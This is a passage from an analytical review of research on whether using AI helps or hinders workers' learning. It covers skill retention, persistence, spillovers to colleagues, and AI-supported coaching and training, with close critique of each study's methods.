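Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but replies that they may get through more tasks. If learning simply adds up across tasks, someone who learns a share *r* of what a colleague learns from each task needs to do 1/*r* times as many tasks to learn as much. If people learned 17% less from each task with AI, *r* would be 0.83, and someone using AI would need to do about 1.2 times as many tasks.

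The 17% gap is in percentage points, so the AI group's score of 50% was about a quarter lower than the other group's 67% (50/67 = 0.75). At that rate, a worker using AI would need about 1.3 times as many tasks to learn the same amount. The true multiple may be higher. If everyone could have scored 20% at the start just from knowing Python, the AI group learned 30 points' worth and the other group 47, and the worker would need about 1.6 times as many tasks.

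The programmers with AI were only fast enough to do about 1.1 times as many tasks. Goedecke points out that half of them spent their time retyping code, and says the rest were 25% faster, which would nearly close the smaller gap. But he drops slow people from the AI group only, so the comparison isn't fair. The programmers who handed everything over to the AI were the fastest, but they fell further short. Their quiz scores imply that they needed to do about 1.7 times as many tasks to learn as much, and their speed would have let them do at most 1.3 times as many.

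Agents could change this calculation considerably. An engineer who completes five tasks in the time one used to take could learn a fifth as much from each and still learn as much overall. This assumes that the learning from each task adds up, which is doubtful. Fifty delegated tasks might show her more of the company's software than ten done by hand, as Goedecke suggests, but if she never debugs anything, she gets no debugging practice from any of them. He also argues that companies pay engineers to deliver software, not to learn, and that engineers may have to set aside time for study as doctors do.

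### Giving up sooner

Learning also requires people to keep going when a problem is hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether using AI briefly makes people give up sooner. In their first experiment, 354 American adults worked through 12 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

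People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. The comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 667 people and tested everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap in scores shrank, with 71% solved by people who had lost the assistant and 77% by the others, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In a third experiment, 201 people answered questions about reading passages. Those who had lost the assistant solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

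Results in the second experiment also varied with how people used the assistant. Of those who had it, 61% said they mainly took answers from it, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same share as the group without AI. Those who ignored the assistant solved 89%, well above the group without AI. They were probably more determined to begin with, although their scores on the easy problems were not clearly higher. People who asked for hints may also have been more determined from the start.

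There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence rather than low ability. They suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Practice could also explain the result, because the group without AI had just done a series of problems alone, which would make the next three easier and less tempting to skip. Both explanations imply that people do worse on their own after relying on AI, but only the first would be a reason to worry about their attitude to work in general. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and the researchers paid people the same whatever they scored and tested them only once, immediately afterwards.

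In these experiments, people chose whether to ask for answers or hints. Bastani and co-authors made that choice for participants in a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, which Fan summarises. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students without AI. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but they did not produce similarly large gains on the exam.

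### Three months of patent drafting

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few workplace studies that cover months and include a test without AI. A random two-thirds of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms that draft patents for Google received an AI drafting assistant for three months. Attorneys who didn't know who had used AI graded the lawyers' work. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that drafts written with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90.

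At the end, the lawyers reviewed a patent draft without AI. The researchers' own summary, Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, reports that senior lawyers who had used the assistant showed better judgement than those who had not. Juniors (less than seven years in practice) showed no average gain, but more of them scored either very well or badly. The economist David Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in a reply quoted in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

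This makes sense if learning depends on what people do with a finished answer. A senior lawyer may learn from an AI draft by comparing it with the one she would have written, but a junior who has no version in mind can't make that comparison. Some juniors may have questioned the draft anyway, while others accepted it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that the researchers explained the split in much the same way.

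The evidence on juniors is thin, however. A Korean-language forum summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that seniors gained 0.45 standard deviations, but that only 24 juniors took the final test, seven of whom had worked without AI. With groups of 17 and seven, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more, so this one could have missed a gain among juniors as large as the seniors'. Also, 42 of the 133 lawyers did not complete the study. Lichtenberg notes that Google supplied the tool, paid the direct costs and employed six of the seven authors.

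### Losing a skill through disuse

Relying on AI may keep juniors from learning a skill, and it may also cause experienced workers to lose skills they already have. The most striking evidence of such loss comes from medicine and involves image recognition, not generative AI. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI that helps to spot them, and in 22.4% of examinations done without the AI afterwards, according to Yao's summary. If the patients in the two periods were similar, the doctors were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

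The cause is uncertain because the study was observational. Examinations were not randomly chosen to go ahead without AI, so these may have involved healthier patients or busier days than before. Liu and colleagues class the evidence as correlational for this reason. The before-and-after figures also don't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or just a habit of looking carefully, which a few weeks without the AI might restore.

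Yao studied a longer period, from 2018 to 2025, using records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. The evidence is less direct because Yao could not see who used AI and inferred it from users solving more problems at the first attempt, making fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick retries. Ordinary users whose practice looked one standard deviation more AI-assisted gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain.

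Yao found no clear link among people who had reached elite contests, which ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Perhaps people who let AI replace their practice don't get through the qualifying rounds. But the difference between the two sets of users would disappear if a hidden factor explained just 2.4% of the remaining variation in both practice style and progress.

Chess is a more encouraging precedent. Yao cites Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaced an opponent, so players still had to choose their own moves. They also had to play in tournaments without it, where they would soon have noticed if they weren't learning.

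### What a good test needs

Few of these studies measure learning well. Fan defines learning as the change, over a period of use, in what someone can do without the tool. The effect of AI is the difference in that change between people who used it and similar people who did not. In an invented example, trainees with AI go from 40 to 55 on a test taken without the tool, while trainees without AI go from 40 to 65. A manager who looks only at the trainees with AI will see that they improved by 15 points, but not that they would have improved by 25 without it.

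Researchers should therefore test people without AI before and after they work with it, and delay the final test to measure what they remember. The tests should use new problems, since people can memorise the answers to old ones. Fan suggests assigning the kind of help at random and recording how people use it, because some will paste in a hint without reading it, while others will question a finished answer.

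Shen and Tamkin quizzed participants without a delay, and Cruces and colleagues asked theirs about a café they had just analysed. Fan describes a supervised trial with 211 students that did include a delayed test, and its results favoured AI. Students who'd had an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and they kept most of that lead for a week. The gains went mainly to students who had asked for explanations. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

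Most studies are also too small. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations. That is about 30 people per group for an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's, 400 for an effect of 0.2, and 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. Fan thinks it sensible to plan for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 when people use AI in ordinary conditions. Only 21% of 56 studies in a review by Liang and co-authors had enough participants by basic standards. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but those records don't show what users can do without AI.

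An employer can check whether staff are learning by occasionally giving them a new problem to solve without AI, even if it can't run a trial with thousands of people. Yao recommends this kind of evaluation because practice records and AI-assisted work now provide little evidence of who has learned.

### Why the support workers learned anyway

The support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study seemed to keep some skill when the AI assistant was down, especially those who had followed its suggestions most closely. On the surface, those workers resemble the programmers who took the AI's code and learned least.

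But the support assistant did a much smaller part of the job. The worker still had to understand the customer's problem, decide whether a suggestion suited it, perhaps change the wording, and read the customer's reply. A programmer who asked AI to solve a whole exercise could paste in the solution, run it and move on without knowing how it worked. Non-technical consultants who used AI to do data science also seem to have done the work without learning how to do it themselves. According to Shen and Tamkin's summary of a study by Wiles and co-authors, they lost the extra ability when they lost the tool.

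The support workers also had far more repetition than the programmers, who met each idea once or twice in half an hour. Customers often have the same problem, such as being unable to open a payslip, so a support worker can reuse a good reply and may eventually type it before the assistant suggests it. Even the support workers needed more than a month with the assistant to show much improvement when working without it, so an hour-long experiment would probably have found no learning among them either.

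The findings may conflict partly because the tests measured different things. The outage data measured how quickly people finished a chat, and the quiz measured whether they understood Trio. A support worker who knows which reply fixes a payroll error but not why it works would look skilled during an outage and might fail a quiz.

A worker who reads, edits and reuses short AI suggestions still practises most of her job. If an AI agent resolves the whole support ticket and sends her a summary, she is in much the same position as the programmers who handed everything over, unless she checks its work and knows enough to tell whether it was right.

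## Do one worker's gains from AI spread to colleagues?

The support workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study were learning partly from each other, because the assistant's suggestions came from the best workers' chats. People who become more skilled by using AI also need less help from colleagues and can give better help. But people who can ask a chatbot may stop asking each other, and then they learn less from their colleagues.

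The evidence for these three channels varies in strength. Evidence from the support centre suggests but does not establish that the assistant spread the best workers' methods. Experiments show that a worker's new skills can save other people time, though the best of these experiments studied ordinary training rather than AI use. The concern that AI users stop asking colleagues for help is based mainly on interviews.

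### Why spillovers are hard to measure

Suppose half the clerks in a payroll office get a chatbot and process 10 more payslips a day. If they also show the other clerks a few tricks, and those clerks process 4 more, comparing the two halves gives an effect of 6, which understates the chatbot users' gain. If the users instead stop answering the other clerks' questions, and those clerks process 4 fewer payslips as a result, the comparison gives 14, which overstates it.

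One way to limit the problem is to give the tool to only a few workers in each group of colleagues. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month trial in which 7,137 workers took part. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings. Firms could buy only a few licences at the time, so the median worker had one close coworker with access. The trial is therefore a fairly clean measure of what Copilot does for one person, but it provides little evidence about an office where everybody has it.

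To measure spillovers, researchers can give a tool to some whole teams and not others, then compare the teams. They can also compare two groups of people who didn't get the tool or the training: those who work closely with someone who did, and those who rarely do.

### Training that saved managers' time

*Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations* (Espinosa and Stanton, 2022) compares people by how closely they worked with trainees. The study did not involve AI, but it is a useful benchmark for how much one worker's skills can benefit others. A Colombian government agency that carries out investigations could afford to train 63 of its 526 frontline workers, and chose them by lottery. The trainees received 120 hours of teaching in late 2018, mostly in legal analysis, writing and subjects specific to their jobs. A separate unit set weekly goals for every employee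 and scored how well each employee met those goals.

The trained workers' average score rose from 71.9% in spring 2018 to 78.5% in spring 2019, while the untrained workers' score fell slightly from 72.6% to 72.1%. The agency's 129 managers received no training, but their average also rose, from 70.8% to 73.0%. The unit scored managers on their own goals, such as planning investigations, and not on their staff's results. They probably improved because fewer people interrupted them. Trained workers' emails to managers fell by 74%, or by 62% after allowing for a general decline in email, and three-quarters of the frontline workers in a later survey said they contacted superiors mainly to ask for help.

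Every manager had some contact with trainees, so Espinosa and Stanton had no unaffected group for comparison. They instead ranked managers by how many emails each had received from the trainees before the training. Scores rose by 5.5 percentage points in the top quarter and hardly changed in the bottom quarter. Using the number of emails, the researchers estimated an average benefit to managers of 3 to 5 points, which is more than managers improved in total, possibly because some had an unusually busy spring in 2018. Using trainees' share of each manager's email from frontline staff, they estimated 0.8 to 1.6 points. They settled on 1 point as a cautious figure.

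Their explanation is a model in which workers solve easier problems alone and take harder ones to a manager. Let the unit of time be what a worker needs for one problem. Write *q* for the share of problems she can't solve alone, *H* for the extra time she loses by asking, *h* for the time each request takes from the manager, and *n* for the number of workers per manager. The share of time the manager has left for his own work is

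S = 1 − n·h·q / (1 + H·q).

Espinosa and Stanton's estimates, rounded, are *q* = 0.8, *H* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.1, with about four workers per manager. At these values, a manager has about 72% of his time for his own work. If training cuts *q* to 0.3 for one of the four workers, that share rises to 76%. The agency trained only about one worker in eight, or one for every two managers, so the average manager would gain about half as much.

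Managers' work counts for more than frontline work in the full model, so even the 1-point gain makes up about 45% of the programme's total benefit. Without that gain, the agency would have had to train 1.9 times as many people to raise output as much. I trust the 45% estimate much less than the fall in emails. The agency doesn't sell what it produces, so Espinosa and Stanton had to infer the value of managers' work from staff numbers and wages, assuming that the agency had chosen both to keep costs down. That assumption is doubtful for a public body with fixed pay scales and very little hiring or firing.

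Untrained frontline workers gained little. Those with the most contact with trainees improved by 3% to 4% more than those with the least. This difference could be due to chance, although some of them had begun to email trained colleagues more often. Helping colleagues also takes time, and in the model a trained worker's own output can fall while the organisation's output rises. An employer who judged training only by each trainee's results would miss the gain to the organisation.

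An AI assistant could free managers in the same way, even if nobody learned anything. If the payroll clerk gets her query from a chatbot, she doesn't have to ask her manager, even if she still can't write it herself. But she can explain queries to the clerk at the next desk only if she understands them.

### An assistant that brought people together

*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some got an AI assistant customised with the company's own knowledge, and the others worked as usual. After three months, people with the assistant had gained more working contacts than the comparison group and exchanged knowledge more often. If AI were replacing conversations, they would be expected to talk to fewer colleagues.

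HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a summary for managers, reports that employees with the assistant added an average of 7.8 collaboration contacts, compared with 1.1 for the others, and 5.2 knowledge-sharing contacts, compared with 0.8. The effects differed by role. Specialists, who worked in technical support, became more sought after as sources of knowledge. Generalists, who worked in sales, gained more in productivity. They each took on about 3.6 more projects, an increase about 2.5 projects larger than that of specialists.

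Perhaps salespeople used the assistant for basic technical questions, took on more projects, and so had more hard questions that only a specialist could answer. The researchers suggest that the assistant frees time for collaboration and makes people more useful to consult. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, emphasises that AI acts as a translator and makes collaboration easier. The experiment provides better evidence that contact increased than of why it increased.

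The two versions also differ on whether the researchers randomly assigned whole teams, as in the earlier one, or individual team members, as in the revision. This matters because a contact involves two people. If a salesman with the assistant starts consulting an engineer without it, both gain a contact and the difference between the groups shrinks. Assigning whole teams reduces that problem but leaves only 42 teams to compare.

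The company's leaders endorsed the assistant and staff attended training sessions, so some of the new contact may have been people talking about the tool. Three months is too short to know whether the contact would last. The gains in projects went to people who had the assistant, so they don't show that colleagues without it produced more.

### Managers and the spread of AI use

Managers may also affect whether AI use spreads through a firm. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, followed more than 30,000 American employees through Gallup surveys. The share who used AI at least several times a week rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. The share was above 40% among senior leaders and in the low 20s among employees who managed no one.

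Employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users of AI than similar employees who did not. The best predictor of seeing a clear strategy was good feedback at work, so Makridis suggests people judge the strategy by how their managers talk to them day to day. Frequent users who trusted their leaders reported larger productivity gains, and they used AI more for learning and ideas and less for routine automation.

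These findings are all correlations. People who use AI every day may pay more attention to the firm's plans for it, and contented employees may rate their leaders, the strategy and their own productivity highly. Makridis deals with part of the problem by following the same people over time, including some who changed employers. Among the job changers, frequent AI use was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more burnout where there was no clear strategy, but only about 0.04 where there was one. Following the same people rules out fixed differences in personality as the explanation, but people don't change jobs at random, and a new employer with a clear AI strategy is probably better run in other ways too. A manager therefore can't use the survey to estimate how many more people would use AI if she explained the strategy better.

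### Questions that colleagues no longer hear

Workers can learn a lot by asking each other for advice. In a sales experiment from before generative AI, described in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues (2020) encouraged some workers to seek advice from a randomly chosen partner in structured meetings. Sales by the encouraged workers rose by more than 15% on average, and the effect lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. The Colombian agency's untrained workers gained much less from their trained colleagues, perhaps because nobody arranged for them to ask for advice.

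Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Many now took their questions first to Claude, the company's own AI model. One senior engineer was sad that juniors came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Another employee estimated that 80% to 90% of their questions went to Claude, but said they asked far more than before. At that rate, someone who used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 30 in total would still ask colleagues 3 to 6. Those may be the harder questions, since interviewees described using Claude for routine matters and people for the rest.

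About half of the interviewees said that collaboration in their team had not changed. The interviewees are also unusual because they have early access to the best AI tools and their employer sells those tools. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and survey answers were not anonymous. The interviews show that some engineers missed these conversations, but not how common this is elsewhere or whether anyone became less skilled as a result.

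The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now normally asks the AI first. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* advises people who want to understand a piece of code to "ask Claude, not the author". Claude helps with all of the team's code changes, so knowing who made a change is no longer enough. Fortune (2026) reports that the team later found work could become lonely and introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches. One of its leaders said she learned something every time she watched a colleague work.

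Other firms use AI so that employees don't have to track down colleagues. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of more than 20 companies, Armstrong and Shah (2026) describe the *cafeteria problem*, in which someone writing a document has to find the right experts, perhaps in the cafeteria, and ask each of them for their part. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb wanted AI to draft applications for drug approval from its existing documents, so that staff wouldn't have to gather everything from experts by hand. This saves everyone time, but the conversations it replaces may also have taught people things they could use on the next project.

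There is little evidence that firms are losing this kind of learning. The executive summary of MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) makes the general point that AI can reduce people's reliance on others for expert advice. In the full report, the concern about falling collaboration comes from a single financial organisation, which noticed less teamwork as AI use grew but could not say that AI was the cause.

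There is better evidence that AI can stand in for a teammate on a particular task. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well on product development problems as pairs without it. A manager might reasonably respond by assigning one person instead of two, but if the second person would have been a junior, she loses a chance to watch an experienced colleague work, and a score for the finished work doesn't measure that loss.

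Fewer questions can therefore be a good or bad sign. Espinosa and Stanton count the fall in emails as a benefit because the trained workers had learned to solve more problems themselves. With AI, people may ask less without having learned anything, and their manager will see the same drop in emails.

### Why would the best workers share what they know?

The best support workers supplied the examples that made the assistant useful but gained nothing from it. They could also lose money. Suppose a firm pays a bonus to its fastest worker, who resolves 2.9 chats an hour. The assistant raises her nearest rival from 2.0 to 2.7, so she could now lose the bonus after one bad month. She also has less bargaining power, because some of what she knows would stay in the tool if she left. If she expects this, she may keep her best methods to herself, for instance by handling difficult cases over the phone.

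A firm could pay a worker for the examples that her recorded chats provide to the AI assistant. A fee for every chat would be simple, but it would reward her for producing more examples when the tool mostly needs good ones. A bonus for solving problems that the assistant can't yet handle would be better targeted, though somebody would have to judge which solutions were new and correct. The firm could also stop ranking her against the colleagues her work helps.

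Saouma and colleagues' sales experiment gives some reason to doubt that payment alone is enough. Rewarding partners for their joint sales raised sales only temporarily, whereas the gains from the structured meetings lasted. AI may change this, because an expert has to explain a method to each new colleague, while a tool can reuse one good example many times. The firm would still need new examples whenever its products changed.

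The people with the most to teach may not be the right ones to test an AI tool. In Armstrong and Shah's study, a property company's AI pilot failed partly because it began with the top brokers, whose needs differed from those of less experienced brokers, who seemed to have more to gain. Firms must also decide how to reward people for answering colleagues' questions. In the 42-team experiment, specialists became more sought after but gained fewer projects than generalists. If a firm like that bases pay on projects, it will reward the salespeople and overlook the engineers who helped them.

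## Does AI-supported training teach better than ordinary coaching and courses?

Firms can build AI into organised training in three different ways. In the payroll clerk's database course, AI could review every query she has written and show a human trainer which mistakes she keeps making, so the trainer knows what to teach. It could play an impatient department head who wants overtime figures by noon but can't say which ones, so she can practise finding out what he needs. Or it could teach her directly by explaining, setting exercises and marking them.

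Each design needs its own comparison. We should compare trainers who use AI with similar trainers who don't, a simulated department head with a colleague playing the part, and an AI tutor with the course it would replace. There is fairly good evidence on AI that helps a trainer, and much less on the other two designs.

### Trainers who could see every call

At a large financial company in western Europe, call-centre agents answer customers' questions about pensions, unemployment and similar matters. About every two weeks, most of them spend 30 to 60 minutes with a personal trainer, a former agent. The trainer used to pick three of the agent's recent calls, write a report on them and discuss it with the agent. In 2023 the company began giving trainers AI-generated data on all the calls. Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues measured the effect of this change in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves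 Worker Productivity* (2025), using 187,839 calls taken by 147 agents in five teams.

The average agent took nearly 200 calls a month, so a trainer who chose three of them heard about 1.5%. Calls about unemployment were the longest, at 15 minutes on average, but made up only 1% of the total. A trainer who chose three calls at random had about a 3% chance of hearing one about unemployment, so an agent could struggle with these calls for months before her trainer noticed. Trainers and agents both complained that the chosen calls were unrepresentative, and they sometimes argued about them.

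The new tool labelled every call by topic, timed how long the agent spoke, stayed silent or kept the customer on hold, and flagged good and bad habits of speech. It sorted calls into categories the company had chosen in advance and was not generative AI. Agents never used it themselves. Their trainers decided what to share with them and gave the advice. Trainers of two teams got the data in May, trainers of two more got it in July, and the fifth team's trainers got it in November, after the study ended.

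The new training shortened the average call by about 60 seconds, or 9% to 10%. The AI assistant in the support centre studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues saved about the same proportion of time. But those support workers had suggestions on their screens, whereas these agents handled calls without AI, so their speed is close to a measure of retained skill, which few workplace studies have. Their speed could also reflect effort, since agents may hurry if they know their trainer can see every call, and the company wanted calls under 600 seconds.

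Agents with less than about four months in the job became 17% faster, and longer-serving agents became 7% faster. The new agents put customers on hold for 19% less time, which suggests they looked things up or asked colleagues less often. They improved most on the topics each had previously found hardest. Training aimed at the gaps in each agent's knowledge would produce that pattern, while hurrying alone wouldn't obviously do so.

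Longer-serving agents mainly learned to talk more efficiently. They reduced their use of filler words such as "um", hedges such as "maybe" and clipped words such as "info" by about a tenth each. When the researchers adjusted for these habits, the estimated reduction in the agents' speaking time shrank by more than half. New agents may have improved their speech just as much, but there were too few of them to tell. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, although customers rated only 7% of calls and the result is statistically weak.

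The result needs caution mainly because only four teams got the new training during the study. Each trainer taught one team, so an unusually good trainer or a new shift pattern in one office could look like an effect of AI. The researchers treated the 147 agents as independent cases when calculating margins of error, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Also, most agents in the comparison team were veterans who no longer took the standard training, and newcomers tend to improve faster than veterans. Fouarge and colleagues partly addressed these problems by comparing the teams that started in May with those still waiting for July, and found much the same effect.

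### Does the feedback need a human to deliver it?

The agents in that study heard about the AI's findings only through their trainers. In an older set of experiments, the AI gave the feedback itself. Xueming Luo and co-authors ran them at two financial technology companies before generative AI was in common use, and *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Weingarden, 2020) describes the results. The researchers randomly assigned 429 sales agents to either a human coach or an AI coach that analysed their conversations with customers. Middle-ranked agents gained most from having the AI coach instead of the human one. The lowest-ranked agents got more feedback than they could absorb, and the highest-ranked disliked taking feedback from a machine.

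Luo and co-authors then tried to fix both problems. When they limited how much feedback the AI gave, a separate group of 100 bottom-ranked agents improved substantially. In a third experiment, 451 bottom- and top-ranked agents each got an AI coach, a human coach, or a manager who passed on the AI's feedback. Bottom- and top-ranked agents both performed best with the manager, and the bottom-ranked agents gained more.

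The manager may have helped just by being a person, or by choosing and explaining what mattered. A trial in surgical training helps separate these explanations. According to the review *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, trainees did better with an expert who used AI data to tailor the feedback than with AI alone or with an expert who read out the AI's words, so having a person deliver the feedback was not enough.

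The same review finds that AI tutors taught simulated surgery about as well as experts did, but not consistently better. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three trials with 281 medical students who had never operated. In one trial, students did equally well with the AI tutor and the human tutor, and in another, those with the AI tutor scored higher. Simulated operations probably suit AI unusually well, because a computer can record every movement, and few office tasks produce data that good.

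A human coach can also make sure that people read the feedback. Hill, Malamut and colleagues, in *AI-enhanced coaching*, report that many schoolteachers who received automated feedback without a coach couldn't find time to read it. In a separate pilot, nine coaches used AI analyses of recorded mathematics lessons in 41 conversations with teachers. More than half of the coaches said this saved them time, and they could discuss a lesson in depth without having watched it. The AI sometimes mislabelled what people said, but coaches worked around the errors. The pilot had no control group, so it doesn't show whether anyone taught better afterwards.

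One member of the team also asked ChatGPT 5.1 to assess three lessons that experts had already rated. Its assessment of the weak lesson was close to the experts'. It differed most from them on the best lesson, where it criticised the teacher for accepting more than one answer to questions that had several correct answers. Three lessons are weak evidence, but they suggest another interpretation of the sales experiments. Luo and co-authors treat the top agents' dislike of AI coaching as an obstacle to learning, but some of those agents may have noticed that the advice was worse than what they already did.

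### Practising on a simulated client

Counselling students usually practise on each other or on actors, which takes time to arrange. AI can play the client at any hour. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested whether this teaches anything, with 94 people who had less than a year of counselling experience. Each participant had a ten-minute text chat with a simulated patient, practised for 20 minutes with a second, and had a final ten-minute chat with a third. During the practice, a randomly chosen group could also read AI comments on each of their messages and better alternatives.

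Among people who practised without feedback, the share of messages that showed strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points, while it rose by 5.4 points among those with feedback. The rise could be due to chance, but the 15-point difference between the groups almost certainly is not. Part of the fall may have occurred because the patient changed between the first and last chats, though that should have affected both groups equally.

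The group with feedback also got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. Louie and colleagues conclude that feedback is necessary for such improvement. That goes a little beyond their data, because the group without feedback also improved slightly, and the difference between the groups on these two skills could be due to chance.

Both groups cut down on inappropriate advice by about the same amount, probably because the researchers had designed the patients to resist suggestions. A counsellor who kept making suggestions soon saw that they weren't working. But the patients reacted much the same to warm and cold messages, so practice gave counsellors no reason to be warm. Similarly, sales trainees could learn nothing about calming real customers if the simulated ones calm down whatever the trainees say.

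People who practised without feedback also became more confident in their listening skills, even though they showed less empathy. A firm that relied on its staff's own opinions would therefore have wrongly concluded that the practice had helped.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to a real job. The session took 75 minutes, and the final test was a chat with another simulated patient. The software that scored the messages was trained largely on the same expert comments as the feedback tool, so some participants may have learned what scores well. Everyone practised with AI, so the trial can't show whether a simulated patient teaches better or worse than an actor or a classmate.

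### Training people to work with AI

Firms also run ordinary training in how to use AI, which is different from using AI to teach. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested two versions of such training with 388 employees at an AI training day held by the clothing retailer Gap. All the participants could use Microsoft's Copilot.

In the first exercise, pairs had half an hour to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Morning pairs could work as they liked, while afternoon pairs had to meet online, talk the plan through and then have Copilot draft it from a transcript of their conversation. The afternoon plans scored an average of 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the morning plans. In the afternoon, 71 of the 97 pairs produced a plan, compared with 93 of 97 in the morning.

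Part of the problem was practical, as 23 of the 62 afternoon pairs whose way of working is known never managed to meet. But the 22 pairs who followed the procedure scored only 12.5, compared with 17.2 for similar morning pairs. Copilot had only a short conversation to draft from and little other information about the department, while the morning pairs could write what they knew directly into the document. The AI model that graded the plans also gave longer plans higher scores, and the afternoon plans were much shorter. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. People may also have been more tired in the afternoon, though Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would need to have several times its usual effect to explain the whole gap.

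Each employee then worked alone on a response to public concerns about AI at Gap. Beforehand, the morning group had a standard lesson on Copilot's features. The afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" by giving it context, questioning its answers and going back and forth. Of the people who handed in a response, 77% of the afternoon group and 62% of the morning group got full marks.

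This result is fragile. The researchers had planned to compare average scores, which were 18.1 and 17.3 out of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. They decided to compare full marks only after finding that 68% of all responses had them. More than half of the afternoon group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the morning group. If we count everyone assigned to each group, 35% of the afternoon group and 39% of the morning group got full marks. The earlier exercise may have worn people out, so this doesn't show that the "thought partner" lesson did harm, but a firm has little reason to prefer it on this evidence.

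All five researchers work for Microsoft. Participants had Copilot throughout, so the scores measure only assisted performance. The result for pairs is still a useful warning to managers who want to prescribe exactly how staff should use AI together. Managers would be wise to try the procedure on a few teams first.

### An AI tutor or a course?

At least one experiment has compared an AI tutor with a class teaching the same workplace skill. The BCG Henderson Institute, a research arm of Boston Consulting Group, used both to teach mid-career professionals problem framing, or working out what question needs answering. *How Gen AI Could Transform Learning and Development* (Goel, Sohoni and Krayer, 2025) reports that the tutor was as effective as the classroom. Hardman, who writes about workplace learning, reports that the experiment had 139 learners and that those with the AI tutor reached the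 same level as the online class 23% faster. Among learners with the lowest starting scores, gains were 32% larger with the tutor. After one session, 53% of learners rated the tutor above the human instructor.

Those are good results for a tutor that many people could use at once. But a study of 139 people split evenly between two groups can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, so the researchers could have missed it if the tutor was moderately worse than the class. Hardman's account doesn't say whether the researchers assigned people at random, and Boston Consulting Group sells advice on AI. The ratings are weak evidence, since people may not know which method teaches them best. Anand and Idan found only a weak link between students' preference for studying with a chatbot and their skill at using one.

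Their experiment also gives reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots help the least knowledgeable as much as this tutor seems to have done. Students who knew least at the start improved most when they worked without ChatGPT, but with it gains were more even, with no obvious extra benefit for those students. This was an exploratory finding from a small sample. A purpose-built tutor may do better because it can set what a beginner learns next, much as the concept map did in the same experiment.

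A book can also show beginners what there is to learn. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared a specially built AI coach, ChatGPT and a handbook among 267 people preparing to negotiate at work. The AI coach made people less afraid, but the handbook was easier to use and left people feeling more capable, because it was comprehensive and they could reread it. In interviews, people said they liked being able to rehearse with AI at any time, but found its advice long-winded and fragmented. These findings concern how people felt, and feeling less afraid doesn't necessarily make someone a better negotiator.

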